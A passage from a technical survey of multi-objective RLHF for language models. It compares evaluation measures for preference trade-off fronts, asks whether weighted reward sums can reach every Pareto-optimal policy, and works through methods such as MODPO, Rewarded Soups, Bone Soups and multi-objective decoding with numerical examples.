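| Preference gap | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

The mean inner product shows the reversal. We compute it by taking the weighted sum of the rewards delivered for each request, using the requested weights, and averaging these sums over all requests. This average can hide one badly served group, so Lee and colleagues also report the worst-preference score, which is the lowest of the weighted sums, and the preference gap, which is the difference between the highest and the lowest. The fixed model has a perfect gap of zero. They warn about this case and interpret the gap only together with the other measures.

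All three measures also depend on the rewards' arbitrary zero points. If we add one point to every harmlessness score, the matched model's gap grows from 0.3 to 1.0, and its worst-served users change from those who want an even balance to those who want only helpfulness. Hypervolume stays the same if we also add one point to the reference point's harmlessness score.

Lee and colleagues' summarization results show how much the measures can disagree. The two objectives were summary quality and faithfulness to the post. Rewarded Soups and Bone Soups blend the weights of separately trained models, RiC puts target rewards in the prompt, and Panacea builds the preference vector into the network's weights.

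| Method | Hypervolume | Mean inner product | Worst-preference score | Preference gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 0.923 | 0.329 | −0.274 | 1.958 |
| Bone Soups | 1.470 | 0.645 | **−0.184** | 2.256 |
| RiC | 1.321 | 0.331 | −0.244 | **1.324** |
| Panacea | 0.790 | **0.670** | −0.618 | 3.139 |
| MAESTRO | **1.478** | 0.604 | −0.282 | 2.153 |

A different method comes first on each measure. Panacea has the lowest hypervolume but the highest mean inner product. Its worst score plus its gap gives about 2.5 for its best-served request, compared with 1.9 for MAESTRO, and such an extreme raises the average. These two objectives barely conflict, so there is little front to cover and small differences determine the ranking. On BeaverTails, MAESTRO came first on all four measures for both pairs of objectives.

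Jiang and colleagues propose an ordering score that does not depend on units. To compute it, they raise the weight on one objective step by step and take the rank correlation between the weight and the model's score on that objective. They rescale the correlation to lie between 0 and 1 and average it over objectives. The matched model would score 1 and the reversed model 0. The weakness is that a model whose scores rise only slightly at each step would also score 1.

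They also report the share of requests whose outcome is not dominated by the outcome of another request to the same model. A low share means that many users could have got a result that was better on at least one objective and no worse on the others by asking for something else. The fixed model would get a share of 100%, because identical outcomes don't dominate each other.

In their largest problems, with 100 types of resource and 100 demands, hypervolume depended heavily on the type of network. On one problem, a network that follows the links between resources and demands reached 33.7 million, while a plain network reached 7.9 million. But the ordering score was only 0.54 for the link-following network, compared with 0.82 for the plain one. If they use the standard rescaling, 0.5 means no correlation, so the network with four times the hypervolume hardly responded to preferences. Only 15%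 of its outcomes were undominated, compared with 13% of the plain network's. These numbers should not be applied to language models, but the same mismatch can arise with any preference-conditioned model. Tan and colleagues guard against it by reporting preference compliance, a check that a language model's behaviour follows the preference vector as it varies.

### Measures of spread and distance

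Other companion measures describe how the points are arranged. Park and Sung (2025), in *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, recommend reporting sparsity alongside hypervolume. For N points, we sort the scores on each objective, square the gaps between neighbours, add the squares across all objectives and divide by N − 1. P, Q and R have gaps of 0.3 and 0.4 on helpfulness and two gaps of 0.3 on harmlessness, so their sparsity is (0.09 + 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.215. Lower sparsity is better, and for fixed end points it is lowest when the gaps are equal. Park and Sung argue that low sparsity together with high hypervolume guards against sets that do well on only a few objectives.

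Judged by sparsity alone, a set of policies that all make nearly the same trade-off scores well. Three policies crowded around Q, at (0.61, 0.59), (0.60, 0.60) and (0.59, 0.61), have a sparsity of 0.0002, a thousand times better than that of P, Q and R. Sparsity also sorts each objective separately, so with three or more objectives, neighbours on one may be far apart on the others.

Spacing is usually the standard deviation of the distance from each point to its nearest neighbour. It is zero for evenly spaced points, but also for two equally tight pairs at opposite ends of the front with nothing in between. Maximum spread, which Tan and colleagues report, is usually the diagonal of the box that the points span. It depends only on the extreme values, so it does not reflect that gap either.

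Inverted generational distance does detect gaps in a set of trade-offs. It is the average distance from each point on a reference front to the nearest point in the set. The true front is unknown for language models, so Yang and colleagues pool the results of the seven methods they compare and use the undominated points as the reference. A method that supplies the whole pooled front gets a perfect zero even if all seven methods are poor. Their own method scored 0.00 to two decimals in one group of simulated users, so the pooled front lay almost entirely on that method's points. This score does not rule out better policies that none of the seven methods found.

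Adding other methods to the comparison can reverse the ranking under this measure too. Pooling X and Y gives a front of three points, and Y ranks first with an average distance of 0.14, against 0.28 for X. If another method then adds four policies close to the middle, at (0.62, 0.58), (0.61, 0.59), (0.59, 0.61) and (0.58, 0.62), most of the pooled front lies near X, and X ranks ahead of Y with an average distance of 0.13 against 0.29. Jiang and colleagues prefer hypervolume to a related distance measure because they find hypervolume more robust when the front has breaks.

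### Judging a set by what users gain

We can also start from the users. Suppose each user has a utility function u that turns a reward vector into a single value, and picks the policy in the set Y that is best by that function. The expected utility of the set is

EU(Y) = average over users of [ max over y in Y of u(y) ]

In the first case, users value a weighted sum of the objectives, with helpfulness weights spread evenly between 0 and 1. X gives every user a utility of 0.6. Y gives 0.75 on average and never less than 0.6, because X's policy lies halfway between the two specialists. No such user would be better off with X, yet X has the larger hypervolume when the reference point is (0.3, 0.3). This disagreement is the main argument for expected utility, which measures what users would gain from a set and requires researchers to specify which users they have in mind.

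The answer depends on those people, though. If they judge a policy by its lower score, X gives them 0.6 and Y only 0.3. Jiang and colleagues object that expected utility remains sensitive to the size of the rewards and the form of the utility function. Some Pareto-optimal policies also add nothing to expected utility when users judge by weighted sums. If we add a policy at (0.4, 0.4) to specialists at (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), expected utility for these users stays the same, because one of the specialists always suits them better. Hypervolume from (0, 0) rises from 0.17 to 0.26, and only the new policy meets the needs of a user who requires at least 0.4 on both objectives.

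The best argument for hypervolume is that it agrees with dominance and needs no survey of users, but it still implicitly assumes how users' requirements are distributed. If each person has a minimum requirement on every objective, drawn uniformly from the range between the reference point and the top of the scale, and accepts only a policy that meets all of them, then the share of people who find an acceptable policy is the hypervolume divided by the volume of that range. For P, Q and R, measured from (0, 0) on a scale from 0 to 1, that volume is 1 and the share is 51%.

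This reading explains the earlier reversals. A reference point of (0.3, 0.3) assumes that everyone requires more than 0.3 on both objectives, so Y's specialists satisfy nobody. Cubing the scores changes which requirements are treated as common. People with strict minimum requirements seem at least as realistic as people who add up weighted scores, and may be more realistic for harmlessness. But when a paper takes its reference point from the worst competitor, that competitor's scores determine the minimums that users are assumed to require.

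For a preference-conditioned model, expected utility measures what users would get if they found the setting that suits them best, while the mean inner product measures what they get from the setting they request. The reversed model has an expected utility of 0.80 but a mean inner product of 0.37, and the difference is the utility users lose because it steers poorly. Another advantage of the mean inner product is that it involves no maximum, so random errors cancel out on average, whereas they inflate both expected utility and hypervolume.

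### What a paper should report

The most useful data to publish with the plot is each method's average reward vector for each requested preference vector, in raw units, along with the number of prompts and the standard errors. Eleven preference vectors and two objectives give 22 averages per method. Readers can then compute hypervolume from any reference point, as well as nearly every other measure in this section.

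A paper that reports a hypervolume should also give the coordinates of its reference point and any rescaling of the rewards. Ideally, researchers should fix the reference point before they see the results, at the lowest scores a developer would accept, so that no competing method can move it. They should then check whether the ranking holds under other reasonable choices. For X and Y, knowing that the lead changes at (0.15, 0.15) is more informative than knowing either hypervolume.

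Researchers should test every method with the same preference vectors and prompts, over several training runs. They should report how many policies and checkpoints they tested, including those they discarded. Choosing checkpoints on one set of prompts and scoring them on another prevents lucky measurements from determining which checkpoints appear in the results. If users can steer the model, researchers should report at least one measure that uses the requested preference vectors, and the worst-preference score to show which users the model serves badly. These steps don't check whether the reward models measure the right thing. That requires evidence other than reward scores.

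## Can weighted sums of rewards reach every point on the front?

Language models normally draw their answers at random, and over the set of all policies that do so, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of rewards. Among policies that always give the same answer to a prompt, weighted sums can miss parts of the Pareto front, whatever the weights. A single trained network lies somewhere between these two cases. Papers on language models often make the broader claim that weighted sums miss parts of the front. Lu and colleagues, for example, write that fixed weights provably fail to capture fronts that are not convex, and use this to argue for changing the weights during training.

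### A point that no weights select

Suppose a developer can choose between three policies, with average helpfulness and harmlessness of (0.9, 0.2), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.9). None dominates another, so all three are Pareto-optimal. With a weight of w on helpfulness and 1 − w on harmlessness, their weighted sums are:

| Policy | Weighted sum | w = 0.3 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful specialist (0.9, 0.2) | 0.2 + 0.7w | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
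| Balanced policy (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Harmless specialist (0.2, 0.9) | 0.9 − 0.7w | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.41 |

The balanced policy always scores 0.5, and at least one specialist always scores 0.55 or more, so no weights select the balanced policy.

On a plot, all points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. Maximising the sum means sliding this line outwards to the last available points it touches. Those points are on the convex hull, the outline a rubber band would make if stretched around the set. The balanced policy sits in a dent, behind the line that joins the two specialists, so no choice of weights selects it. *Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning* (2022) describes the same limit for optimisation in general, where a front can have dents or break into separate pieces.

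Some real problems have such dents. Jiang and colleagues built a simulated city for GraphAllocBench in which a policy allocates whole units of resources, and they test it without randomness. They designed several of the problems to have dented fronts and trained on them with a smooth form of Tchebycheff scalarization, an alternative to weighted sums.

### Mixing policies by chance

If the developer flips a fair coin for each prompt and uses the helpful specialist on heads and the harmless one on tails, the average reward vector is (0.55, 0.55), which dominates the balanced policy. Any probability of heads between 43% and 57% gives at least 0.5 on both objectives.

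Mixing policies does not always help, and the ones worth mixing are neighbours on the convex hull. In the hypervolume example, policies P, Q and R score (0.9, 0.3), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.2, 0.9). A fair coin flip between P and R averages (0.55, 0.6), which Q dominates.

Randomness isn't essential either. If each of the three policies scored the same on every prompt, a developer could use a fixed rule to send 50 of 100 prompts to each specialist and still average (0.55, 0.55). *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives a similar example in which an agent repeatedly chooses between actions worth (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Alternating between the first two is better on both objectives than always taking the third, as long as each step's reward counts for more than half as much as the reward before it.

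All of this concerns averages. Suppose every answer gets the average scores of the policy that produced it. Each answer from the coin flip then scores 0.2 on one objective, while each answer from the balanced policy scores 0.5 on both. A user who needs at least 0.4 on both would accept every answer from the balanced policy and none from the coin flip. The survey gives medical treatment as a case where deciding by coin flip may be inappropriate. For a chatbot, the equivalent would be refusing half of all borderline requests and answering the other half without caution, when people wanted a careful answer each time.

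If each answer has to be balanced, the reward should measure balance within each answer. A developer could score each response by the lower of its two rewards and train the policy to maximize the average score. The balanced policy would get 0.5 and the coin flip 0.2. Because this is a single reward, the usual RLHF methods apply, but no weighted sum of the two original rewards is equivalent to it.

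### Why the achievable set is convex

A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Let π and π′ be any two policies with reward vectors R(π) and R(π′). A policy that follows π with probability λ and π′ otherwise has the reward vector

λR(π) + (1 − λ)R(π′)

because an average reward is a sum of rewards multiplied by probabilities. As λ goes from 0 to 1, this covers the whole line between the two vectors. The set of all achievable reward vectors is therefore convex, provided that every mixture counts as an available policy.

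The mixture can also be written as a single policy that produces one token at a time. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives a construction that carries over directly to text. At each step, the combined policy averages the two policies' probabilities for the next token, giving more weight to the policy more likely to have written the text so far. Suppose one policy always writes "Yes, gladly" and the other always writes "No, sorry". After "Yes", the first policy gets all the weight, so the next word is "gladly". Averaging the two policies equally at every step would sometimes produce "Yes, sorry", which neither policy would write.

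If the achievable set is convex, weighted sums can reach every point on the front. No achievable point is higher than a given front point on every objective, so the achievable set does not overlap the region of points that are. That region is also convex, and two convex sets that do not overlap can always be separated by a straight line, or by a flat surface when there are more than two objectives. The slope of that line gives non-negative weights for which the front point has the highest weighted sum.

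Some of the weights may be zero, in which case the maximisers can include weakly Pareto-optimal policies such as E in the first section's table. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, prove a stronger result for problems with finitely many states and actions. Building on another group's 2022 proof of convexity, they show that the achievable set is a polytope, a shape with flat faces and finitely many corners, so the policies that maximise some weighted sum with all weights above zero are exactly the Pareto-optimal ones.

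The corners of the polytope are deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same situation. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that, with K objectives, mixing at most K such policies is enough to get the best score under any rule that rewards improvement on every objective. If the objectives were helpfulness and harmlessness, a mix of at most two policies would be enough.

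Lu and colleagues cite two surveys for their claim that weighted sums fail, and both also contain the result for random policies. The 2014 survey concludes that a full Pareto set is needed only when policies must be deterministic and users may value the objectives non-linearly. Otherwise, the policies found with weighted sums are enough, since mixing them produces the rest. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) repeats this conclusion.

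### Adding the penalty for leaving the base policy

Zhong and colleagues include the RLHF penalty for leaving the base policy π₀ in each objective:

Jᵢ(π) = average of rᵢ − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The argument still works because the KL divergence is convex, so a mixture's divergence from π₀ is never larger than the average divergence of the policies in it. A mixture therefore does at least as well on every Jᵢ as the average of its policies. The achievable set may no longer be convex, but the region on or below its front is, so the separating line still exists.

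Because the weights sum to one, the weighted sum of these objectives is the weighted RLHF objective from the first section. Solving this objective exactly for every choice of weights therefore gives the whole penalised front. Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026) reach the same conclusion in *SURF* for a broader class of decision problems. Under their assumptions, each preference vector has exactly one solution, and every Pareto-optimal point is the solution for some preference vector.

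However, most papers plot average rewards without the penalty, and a policy that is Pareto-optimal with the penalty may be dominated without it. In the earlier example, a full answer scores (3, 0), a refusal scores (0, 2) and a third response scores (2, 1.8). Suppose the base policy gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. With equal weights and β = 1, the best policy has average rewards of (2.47, 0.53). A policy that chooses evenly between the full answer and the third response averages (2.5, 0.9), which is better on both rewards. It scores lower with the penalty because its divergence from the base policy is 0.64, compared with 0.03 for the other policy. A developer who treats closeness to the base policy as a means rather than a goal should therefore vary β as well as the weights.

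### What a single network can reach

The theorems cover all probability distributions over responses, but a network with a fixed number of parameters can represent only some of them. An extreme example shows how this can create a dent. Imagine a model that writes two words and chooses each one independently, taking it from a helpful answer with probability p and from a refusal otherwise. The result is helpful only if both words come from the helpful answer, and harmless only if both come from the refusal. The average scores are

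(p², (1 − p)²)

At p = 0.5 the model scores (0.25, 0.25). No other model of this type dominates it, but every weighted sum is highest at p = 0 or p = 1, so no weights select p = 0.5. A model that conditions its second word on the first can make the two match and so reach (0.5, 0.5).

Real language models can condition on the text they have written so far, but they have other limits, and the convexity theorem does not rule out dents caused by those. Limits don't always cause dents, though. Grand-Clément gives an example of policies without memory, evaluated under two models of their environment, whose reward vectors form a curve. The curve is not a convex set, but it bulges outwards, so weighted sums still reach every point on it. Policies with memory can do better on both objectives, but this gap comes from the lack of memory, and changing the weights wouldn't close it.

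Zhong and colleagues prove that their method, Panacea, recovers the entire front for almost every preference vector, using either weighted sums or Tchebycheff scalarization. They assume that the model can represent every distribution over responses and that training reaches the maximum for every preference vector. They call these assumptions easy to satisfy, which seems too optimistic. Panacea trains only a small set of added parameters, and gradient training of a large network is not guaranteed to find the best policy.

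They also report that the fronts they measured were convex, as the theory predicts. This is weak evidence for the fronts trained with weighted sums, because perfect training on a weighted sum never reaches a point inside a dent. Those measured fronts would look convex even if the true front had dents.

Lu and colleagues base part of their case on the complicated, non-convex relation between a network's parameters and its rewards. That relation doesn't by itself make the front non-convex, because the front depends on which reward vectors are achievable, regardless of how training reaches them. The relation can make gradient steps stall at a poor policy, but a better optimiser could then improve the result with the same reward weights. Changing the weights during training may also help, but its success would not show that fixed weights cannot reach the point. The experiments compare the new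 methods with only three fixed weightings, so they cannot show whether fixed weights miss a point because the front is non-convex there, because training stalled, or because reaching it requires a fourth weighting.

A developer who finds a dent in the front can keep two trained models and choose between them at random for each conversation. Adjusting the odds achieves any average on the line between the two models, even if no single network could. However, the developer must store and serve both models, and individual answers are no more balanced than before.

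### Ties and uneven spacing

Even when weighted sums can reach every point on the front, choosing the weights may give poor control over which one training finds. Qiu and colleagues illustrate this with two actions that score (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). If we treat these as two responses to a prompt, scored on helpfulness and harmlessness, every mixture of them is Pareto-optimal and the front is the straight line between them. The best policy always gives the more helpful response if the weight on helpfulness is above 0.5, and always gives the more harmless one if it is below 0.5. Mixtures of the two are optimal only at exactly 0.5, where they all have the same weighted sum, so a developer cannot use the weight to choose among them.

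Such ties are normal without a KL penalty, because the faces of a polytope are flat. The penalty breaks them. If the base policy gives each response a probability of 0.5, the best policy gives the helpful response a probability of σ(0.6(2w − 1)/β).

| Helpfulness weight | Helpful response, no penalty | Helpful response, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | anything from 0 to 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.77 |
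| 0.7 | 1 | 0.92 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 1.00 |

Each weight now has one best policy, but evenly spaced weights give unevenly spaced points on the front. Moving the weight from 0.4 to 0.6 covers 54% of the front, while moving it from 0.8 to 1 covers about 2%. A smaller β makes the results change faster around the middle weights, and as β approaches zero the tie returns. Trying more weights between 0.4 and 0.6 would fill the gaps on a plot, which could otherwise be mistaken for unreachable regions.

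SURF chooses the weights to correct this. For two objectives, let v(w) be the speed at which the point moves along the front as the weight changes. Adding up this speed gives the distance covered so far, and dividing by the total length gives the fraction of the front covered:

Φ(w) = ∫₀ʷ v(p) dp / ∫₀¹ v(p) dp

To place N + 1 points evenly, SURF uses the weights at which Φ equals 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1. In the two-response example, five evenly spaced points require helpfulness weights of about 0, 0.41, 0.50, 0.59 and 1.

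For a language model, nobody knows Φ in advance. The method therefore trains policies at some initial weights, estimates Φ from the distances between neighbouring reward vectors, and trains again at better weights, starting from the previous policies. Jiang, Huang and Chen prove that the error in Φ shrinks by a constant factor each round, down to a floor of order 1/N². The proof assumes two objectives, a smooth front, a problem that becomes convex after a change of variables, and training that gets close to the best policy. In their language model experiments, they report more even coverage than the baselines. Evenness still depends on the units of the rewards.

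### Tchebycheff scalarization

Tchebycheff scalarization (also spelled Chebyshev) replaces the weighted sum with the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point. The ideal point z combines the best achievable score on each objective, usually with a tiny margin added, and no single policy normally reaches it. Training looks for the policy that minimises

T_w(π) = max over i of wᵢ(zᵢ − Rᵢ(π))

For the three policies at the start of the section, the ideal point is (0.9, 0.9), ignoring the margin. With equal weights, the results are:

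| Policy | Shortfall on helpfulness | Shortfall on harmlessness | Largest weighted shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful specialist | 0 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| Balanced policy | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Harmless specialist | 0.7 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Coin flip between specialists | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.175 |

Among the three original policies, the balanced one scores best for any helpfulness weight between about 0.36 and 0.64, so Tchebycheff scalarization can select points in a dent. But if the coin flip is available, it scores better than the balanced policy here too, because the shortfalls are calculated from average rewards. Switching from weighted sums to Tchebycheff therefore does not make each answer balanced. To do that, a developer would have to calculate the largest shortfall for each response and then average the results, which gives 0.20 for the balanced policy and 0.35 for the coin flip.

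The method also breaks ties along flat parts of a front. In Qiu and colleagues' two-response example, the best policy gives the helpful response with a probability equal to the helpfulness weight. Eleven evenly spaced weights therefore give eleven evenly spaced points, although the spacing would generally be uneven on a curved front. For random policies, weighted sums can already reach the whole front, so the method's main theoretical advantage is control over which point is chosen.

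Qiu and colleagues prove that minimising T_w under all positive weights finds every weakly Pareto-optimal policy, whether or not the policies are random. These include all Pareto-optimal policies but also some dominated ones. For example, with a helpfulness weight of 0.6, a policy at (0.5, 0.45) ties with the balanced policy at (0.5, 0.5), because the largest weighted shortfall for both is 0.24, on helpfulness. If the minimiser is unique, it is Pareto-optimal. Adding a small multiple of the sum of all weighted shortfalls, as in the 2014 survey, prevents such ties because improving any objective then lowers the total being minimised.

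Smooth Tchebycheff scalarization solves the same problem with a different formula:

S_w(π) = μ log Σᵢ exp(wᵢ(zᵢ − Rᵢ(π))/μ)

The result is never below the largest weighted shortfall, and exceeds it by at most μ log m for m objectives. With two objectives and μ = 0.1, the difference is at most 0.07. Every objective affects the result, so with positive weights the minimiser is always Pareto-optimal. For random policies, varying the weights finds the whole front at any μ above zero.

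For deterministic policies, μ must be small enough, because a large μ makes the formula rank policies much as a weighted sum does. In the three-policy example with equal weights, the balanced policy wins only when μ is below about 0.6. But if μ is very small, the gradient comes almost entirely from the worst objective and changes abruptly when another becomes the worst, which was the main difficulty with the original version.

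Both versions need an ideal point, so a developer has to find the best score on each objective first or estimate it during training. The shortfalls also depend on averages over many responses, so the developer cannot replace each response's reward with that response's largest shortfall, as the coin flip example showed.

Qiu and colleagues' algorithm deals with these problems by changing the weights in the sum throughout training. In each round, it estimates the best achievable score on each objective, moves weight towards the objective with the largest weighted shortfall, and updates the policy for the new weights. The final policy picks at random from the policies of all rounds. In the three-policy example, the rounds would alternate between the two specialists, and the result would approach the coin flip.

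The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. Smoothing helps the method learn the weights faster but doesn't improve this overall rate. The guarantee applies to problems with a manageable number of states, and the bound on the number of rounds grows with the square of the number of states. For a language model, each possible partial text is a state, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens.

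The algorithm also works only for stochastic policies, because it relies on mixing policies at random. Qiu and colleagues leave open how to design an efficient algorithm for deterministic policies, where weighted sums can miss parts of the front.

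## How can many trade-offs be obtained from a few separately trained models?

The most direct way to map the front is multi-objective RLHF (MORLHF), which trains a separate policy for every preference vector, each on its own weighted sum of rewards. By the argument in the previous section, perfect training at every preference vector would recover the whole penalised front, so later papers treat MORLHF as the standard to match. But the number of runs grows quickly with the number of objectives. With weights in steps of 0.1, two objectives take 11 runs, three take 66 and four take 286. At about nine GPU-hours per run, the rate in the experiments of Lee and colleagues, four objectives would need more than 2,600 GPU-hours. Even then, trade-offs between two trained preference vectors require a random choice between the neighbouring policies.

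### MODPO: cheaper runs, but just as many

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, made each run cheaper by removing the reinforcement learning. Their method, MODPO, extends direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced earlier that year. DPO rearranges the closed-form optimum so that the reward appears in terms of the policy that maximises it:

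r(x, y) = β log[π★(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The Z(x) term is the same for both responses in a comparison, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from the other. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that trains the language model directly on people's choices.

For two objectives, suppose a developer has comparisons for helpfulness and a finished reward model r₂ for harmlessness. The best policy for the weighted sum w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ obeys the same equation, with the weighted sum on the left. Solving it for r₁ and inserting the result into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the MODPO loss:

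−log σ( (β/w₁)Δ − (w₂/w₁)[r₂(winner) − r₂(loser)] )

Here Δ is log(π/π₀) for the winner minus log(π/π₀) for the loser. The second term, the margin, corrects each helpfulness comparison for the difference in harmlessness between the two responses.

Suppose people prefer a full answer to a refusal 73% of the time, a one-point lead on helpfulness, while the harmlessness model scores the full answer two points lower than the refusal. With equal weights and β = 1, the margin is −2. The average loss is lowest when σ(2Δ + 2) = 0.73, so Δ = −0.5, and training multiplies the odds of the full answer by about 0.61. Plain DPO on the same comparisons would multiply them by about 2.7.

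Zhou and colleagues prove that the loss has the same optimum as MORLHF. The proof uses the true harmlessness reward, but in practice the margin comes from an estimate of it. A finite set of comparisons also provides little information about responses unlike those it contains. The loss divides by w₁, the weight on the objective with the comparisons, so w₁ must be above zero.

On a safety task built from BeaverTails, MODPO took 4.0 GPU-hours per model and MORLHF took 13.8. On long-form question answering, MODPO took 9.4 and MORLHF took 34.0. To compare the safety fronts, Zhou and colleagues used two existing reward models in place of annotators, so the true rewards were known. MODPO's front was at least as good as MORLHF's at both values of β tested, though at β = 0.5, where its lead was larger, its policy was also further from the base policy. Zhou and colleagues scored models every tenth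 of an epoch and plotted only results that lay on a front, so the upward bias from selecting checkpoints probably affects both methods.

### Averaging the parameters of specialists

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, reduced the number of runs to one per objective. They fine-tune one specialist for each reward, all from the same starting model, and then average the specialists' parameters:

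θ = λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂, with λ₁ + λ₂ = 1

The coefficients can simply equal the preference vector, or the developer can try several on validation prompts and keep the best.

Networks are not linear, so an average of two good networks could easily be useless. Rewarded Soups relies on an assumption called linear mode connectivity. For every reward R_k, the merged model must score at least as well as the average of the specialists:

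R_k(λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂) ≥ λ₁R_k(θ₁) + λ₂R_k(θ₂)

The right-hand side is what a developer would get on average by choosing between the two specialists at random for each conversation. Connectivity therefore means that the merged model does at least as well on average as this random choice, with only one model in memory. It does not imply that the merged model is Pareto-optimal, and Rame and colleagues state Pareto-optimality as a separate working hypothesis.

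A small example from Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, shows the difference. The "model" has two parameters, x and y, and the rewards are

r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)² and r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

One specialist sits at (1, 1) and the other at (3, −1). For a user who weights the rewards equally, the options compare as follows:

| Option | Parameters | r₁ | r₂ | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
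| Coin flip between specialists | – | −4.00 | −10.00 | −7.00 |
| Average with λ = (0.5, 0.5) | (2, 0) | −2.00 | −5.00 | −3.50 |
| Best average of the specialists | (2.43, −0.43) | −4.08 | −1.63 | −2.86 |
| Exact optimum | (2, −0.6) | −3.56 | −1.64 | −2.60 |

Connectivity holds here, and the equal average is much better than the coin flip. But the parameters (1.61, −0.28) give almost the same r₁ as the equal average and raise r₂ to about −4.0. The second reward is four times as sensitive to y as the first, so a good compromise should stay closer to the second specialist on y than on x, which a single averaging coefficient cannot do. If the two rewards had the same relative sensitivity to x and y, the averages would trace the front exactly.

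Connectivity depends on the specialists staying close to each other. Rame and colleagues note that it fails for networks trained from scratch, and credit pre-training with keeping fine-tuned networks close enough to average. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an extreme case. Attention layers multiply "query" and "key" matrices together, so reversing the sign of both leaves a model's behaviour unchanged. But averaging the original and reversed models equally sets both matrices to zero, which destroys the layer.

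The theory gives little assurance about intermediate points. Rame and colleagues prove that their hypotheses hold approximately when rewards are quadratic and their curvatures share the same axes, assumptions they consider reasonable for models that stay close together. Shi and colleagues construct cases under the usual KL penalty where provably no average of the specialists is optimal, but they do not establish how common such cases are.

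In 2023 experiments with LLaMA-7B and two reward models for summaries, the averages in Rewarded Soups traced fronts of nearly the same shape as MORLHF's. Rame and colleagues measured the area between each front and an ideal point, so a smaller area is better. Rewarded Soups had an area of 0.367 on news summaries, compared with 0.340 for MORLHF, and 1.176 on Reddit posts, compared with 1.186.

### Bone Soups: specialists trained on mixed rewards

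Xie and colleagues keep the averaging but train less extreme models. With two objectives, one model learns from a reward that puts weight b on the first objective and 1 − b on the second, and the other model learns from the reverse. For a requested preference vector w, the merging coefficients have to reproduce the requested mix of rewards:

bλ₁ + (1 − b)λ₂ = w₁
(1 − b)λ₁ + bλ₂ = w₂

Since w₁ + w₂ = 1, the solution is λ₁ = (w₁ + b − 1)/(2b − 1) and λ₂ = 1 − λ₁. With more than two objectives, the reward weights form a matrix B, and the coefficients are λ = B⁻¹w.

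With b = 0.7, a request for (0.5, 0.5) gives equal coefficients, and a request for (0.7, 0.3) returns the first model unmixed. In the two-parameter example, training at b = 0.6 and merging the models with equal coefficients gives (2, −0.58), whose weighted sum of −2.601 almost matches the optimum of −2.600. The trained models are now close to the requested trade-off, so averaging changes their parameters less.

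The method does worse at the ends of the front. With b = 0.7, putting all the weight on the first objective gives coefficients of 1.75 and −0.75, so the merged model lies outside the segment between the two trained models, where linear connectivity guarantees nothing. In the example with b = 0.6, the same weighting gives roughly (1, 0.06) and an r₁ of −0.87, while an ordinary specialist would score 0. A developer who cares about the extremes could also keep the ordinary specialists, which would take two more training runs.

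Xie and colleagues choose b from 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 by training at each value for a fifth of the usual steps and comparing hypervolume. If none of this training can be reused, the search adds 60% to the training steps. After merging, they move the parameters a further 10% to 50% away from the base policy, choosing the amount on validation data. That step alone could raise reward scores, so it may account for part of the method's lead.

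### Fitting a cheap model of the front

Merging models requires no new training, but scoring each merged model still requires generating and grading answers to many prompts. *MAP* (2024) reduces this work by scoring a limited number of merges, fitting a quadratic function of the merging coefficients to each objective's score, and searching the fitted functions for undominated combinations of coefficients.

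In the two-parameter example, if λ is the share of the second specialist, the rewards along the line of averages are exactly −8λ² and −20(1 − λ)². Three scored merges would determine each curve, and the developer could then calculate the best λ for any preference vector. For a real network, the quadratic comes from a Taylor expansion, which is accurate only for small changes in the parameters. More models also require more scored merges, since a full quadratic in eight coefficients has 45 unknowns per objective. For many models, *MAP* offers a nested variant that merges them in stages but does not give a complete front.

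Better coefficients cannot make up for poor models in the average. In the example, even perfectly fitted coefficients would give the best average, at −2.86, which is below the optimum of −2.60.

### Combining predictions with MOD

Shi and colleagues leave the parameters alone and combine the specialists' predictions while the response is being written. Their rule for multi-objective decoding (MOD) follows from the closed-form optimum. A perfectly trained specialist for reward rᵢ satisfies πᵢ ∝ π₀ exp(rᵢ/β), so rᵢ/β equals log(πᵢ/π₀) plus a constant for each prompt. Inserting this into the optimum for a weighted sum gives

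π_w ∝ π₀ exp(Σ wᵢrᵢ/β) ∝ π₀ Π (πᵢ/π₀)^wᵢ = Π πᵢ^wᵢ

The base policy cancels because the weights sum to one. In the first section's example, the helpfulness specialist gave the full answer odds of about 80 to 1, and the harmlessness specialist gave it odds of 0.54 to 1. The geometric mean of these odds is 6.6 to 1, a probability of 0.87, which is the same as training on equal weights would produce. The specialists must share the same base policy and the same β. If one used half the other's β, its reward would count double.

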